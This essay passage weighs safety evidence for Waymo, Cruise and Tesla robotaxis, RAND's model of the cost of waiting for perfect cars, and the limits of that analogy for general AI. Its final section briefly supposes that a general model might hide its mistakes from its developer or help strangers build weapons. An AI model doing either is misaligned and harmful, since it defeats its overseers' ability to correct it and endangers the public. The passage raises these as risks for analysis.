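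The IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that nobody can work out their crash rates without that mileage. Tesla has released a partial figure, claiming no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. This is encouraging, because human drivers at the IIHS rate would have had four or five injury crashes in that distance. But the figure excludes miles driven with a safety monitor aboard, and Tesla keeps its driverless cars on slow streets. Three million miles is only about 1% of the distance that RAND calculated would be needed to assess death rates.

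### What waiting would cost

In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated how many lives Americans would save by allowing self-driving cars at different levels of safety. They ran their model for 500 possible futures, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

| | Allow cars that are 10% safer than people | Wait for nearly perfect cars |
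|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In all 500 futures, an early start saved more lives in the long run, but the cars' initial safety advantage contributed very little to this. About 37,000 people were dying on American roads each year. Cars that were 10% safer and drove 5% of the miles would prevent about 185 of those deaths, while cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would prevent about 27,000. Selling early saves lives in the model mainly because buyers take decades to replace their cars, so an earlier start brings the larger reduction in deaths forward.

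The model also assumes that cars improve faster when more people use them. Waymo's record weakens that assumption. Its cars have driven 271 million miles, less than a hundredth of one per cent of what Americans drive in a year, yet they became much safer than the average driver in the cities it chose. Waymo didn't have to sell mediocre cars to the whole country first. But once the cars are this good, expanding slowly means more serious crashes. By its own figures, Waymo has prevented about 55 crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Ten times the mileage with the same advantage would have prevented about 550.

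Kalra herself raised the main objection, that public anger over one crash could halt the whole industry. If starting early risks a scandal that permanently ends self-driving cars, and waiting carries no such risk, then on the table's numbers waiting saves more lives only when the risk is above 47% (1 − 580,000/1,100,000). That is a very high threshold, and a scandal that only delayed the cars until 2040 would have roughly the same outcome as waiting. But a scandal matters more to a single company, which may not survive it.

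(Kalra's husband ran a company that was developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this, and said that he had no influence on the research.)

### How three companies widened use

Waymo expanded one city at a time. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and kept off freeways until late 2025. It began with very few miles in each city, but grew faster in each new one.

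| City | Driverless miles in the first year | Driverless miles in 2024 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 74,000 (2020) | 20.9 million | 4 times |
| San Francisco | 70,000 (2022) | 13.5 million | 14 times |
| Los Angeles | 140,000 (2023) | 5.03 million | 36 times |

The growth rates are rough, since Waymo wasn't operating for the whole of each first year. Growing 36-fold in a year would be a big step for a company with no other evidence. Waymo had its record in two earlier cities, which makes that growth more reasonable, as long as Los Angeles is similar to them.

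Cruise, which General Motors controlled, tried to expand much faster. In June 2022 it began charging for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides across the city at any hour. By then Cruise was also starting up in several other cities. A week after that decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state asked the company to halve its fleet.

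On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise told reporters about the human driver but not about the dragging. It played a video of the crash to state officials, who said they saw only the part up to the first stop. A law firm hired by Cruise found that a poor internet connection may have cut the video short and that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it. On 24 October California suspended the company's permits, partly for misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and corrected the software in 950 cars. In 2024 it admitted to filing a false report with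 federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis that December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

Tesla released its system to customers early and relied on them to supervise it. It gave the software it calls Full Self-Driving to a small group of owners in October 2020, and by November 2022 any buyer in North America could use it. This approach is dangerous because people are bad at supervising a machine that nearly always works. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes that the monotony tires them and that many trust the system too much. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration finished a study of Autopilot, an older Tesla system, and found 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused it.

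Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) counted about a dozen cars, each with an observer in the front seat. By October 2026 NHTSA put the fleet at about 1,000, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. By 2025 Tesla's customers had driven billions of miles with the supervised system, but those miles showed how the car and an attentive person do together. The company still needed a small trial to find out how the cars would do without a driver.

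### What the accidents taught

Crashes largely meet the conditions for learning from accidents, because people notice them, the car records them, and the company can send a correction to every car. In this industry, a "recall" is usually a software update. Even so, Waymo has had trouble making its corrections work.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. The Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars driving past such a bus, including one while a pupil was crossing the road. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025. But Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations known to NHTSA came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

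Part of the cause may lie outside the driving software. Head Topics reported that in January 2026 a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were there. A software update would not have prevented that.

Freeways caused similar problems. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles on city streets when it opened freeways to its passengers, but its cars had learned little about closed lanes from those miles. In April 2026 a car in Phoenix failed to obey a ramp-closure sign. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, but in May cars near San Francisco still entered construction zones. In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars, as *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) reported. In November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then issued two more recalls on one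 day, covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for how its cars handle closed lanes, a problem it was still working to correct, and the other was for how they respond to police hand signals.

Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. California, to its credit, treated the near misses as a warning. It could have taken the lack of injuries as proof that the cars coped, as NASA did with the foam that fell during shuttle launches.

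Tesla faces investigations too. Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported in June that a Tesla using an automated driving feature had hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. NHTSA has been investigating Full Self-Driving since October 2025 over cars running red lights and driving in the wrong lane. Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA)'s Driverless Cybercab Draws a Federal Safety Probe* reported that the agency also opened an inquiry into the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, in September 2026, soon after the first rides. An open investigation doesn't show that the cars are at fault. The number of investigations is also a poor way to rank the companies, since Waymo attracts many partly because it drives so many miles without anyone at the wheel.

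### What rivals did

A cautious self-driving car company had less to lose to its rivals than a cautious developer of frontier models does. Cruise's cars endangered people near them, and Waymo could protect its own passengers without persuading Cruise to slow down. California could suspend Cruise and let Waymo continue without a treaty or an agreement between companies. Waymo was still serving San Francisco after Cruise left, so it didn't lose the market by being slower.

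A careful company can still suffer for a rival's accident if the public blames the technology as a whole. Teoh and colleagues mention two crashes that each reduced public confidence and ended the driverless programme of the company involved. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise had a crash in 2023. The rest of the industry continued after both crashes.

### What three companies cannot prove

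The records of three companies are weak evidence that Waymo succeeded because it was patient and Cruise failed because it hurried. If one of the three was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to pace, there was a one-in-three chance that it would be the fastest. Cruise's dishonesty may have mattered more than its speed. A slower company could have had the same crash and hidden it, and a company as fast as Cruise might have kept its permits by telling officials everything.

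The companies also differ in more than pace. Waymo and Cruise fitted their cars with laser sensors and used detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo had worked on the problem since 2009 with the backing of a very rich parent company, so its slow expansion may be a result of having money as much as a cause of its safety record.

The crash data can't settle the question either. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars and 64 of Waymo's, but their crash rates can't be compared without Cruise's mileage. The periods also differ, since Waymo's own figures cover all years up to 2026, Cruise took its cars off the road in 2023, and Tesla's driverless miles date only from this year.

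### How far the case carries over to general AI

Fleets of driverless cars and general AI models are both prone to correlated failures, and both change often, which makes old evidence less reliable. A good record in one setting is weak evidence of how either will perform in the next, as Waymo found on freeways. The worst failures of both are too rare for any practical trial to rule out.

The differences between self-driving cars and general AI models are larger than the similarities. A car's harms are local, visible and countable. When a car hits someone, people notice within seconds, and the police already record how often human drivers do the same. General models have no unit like the mile, because a thousand conversations might include recipes, legal advice and a plea for help from someone in despair. A harmful answer may take months to do its damage, in a place where nobody connects it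 to the model. A general model might also try to hide its mistakes from its developer or help strangers build weapons, which a car does not do. A faulty car can kill several people, but people can still withdraw the fleet.

These differences depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A hospital that uses a model only to read scans can compare how many tumours it misses with how many its doctors miss. RAND's reasoning then applies quite well, and people could die while the hospital waits for a perfect scan reader. If the same model also writes software for a thousand companies and works unsupervised on its own successor, there is no human accident rate to compare it with, and we can't tell how it will behave in that work from how well it reads scans, however many it has read.
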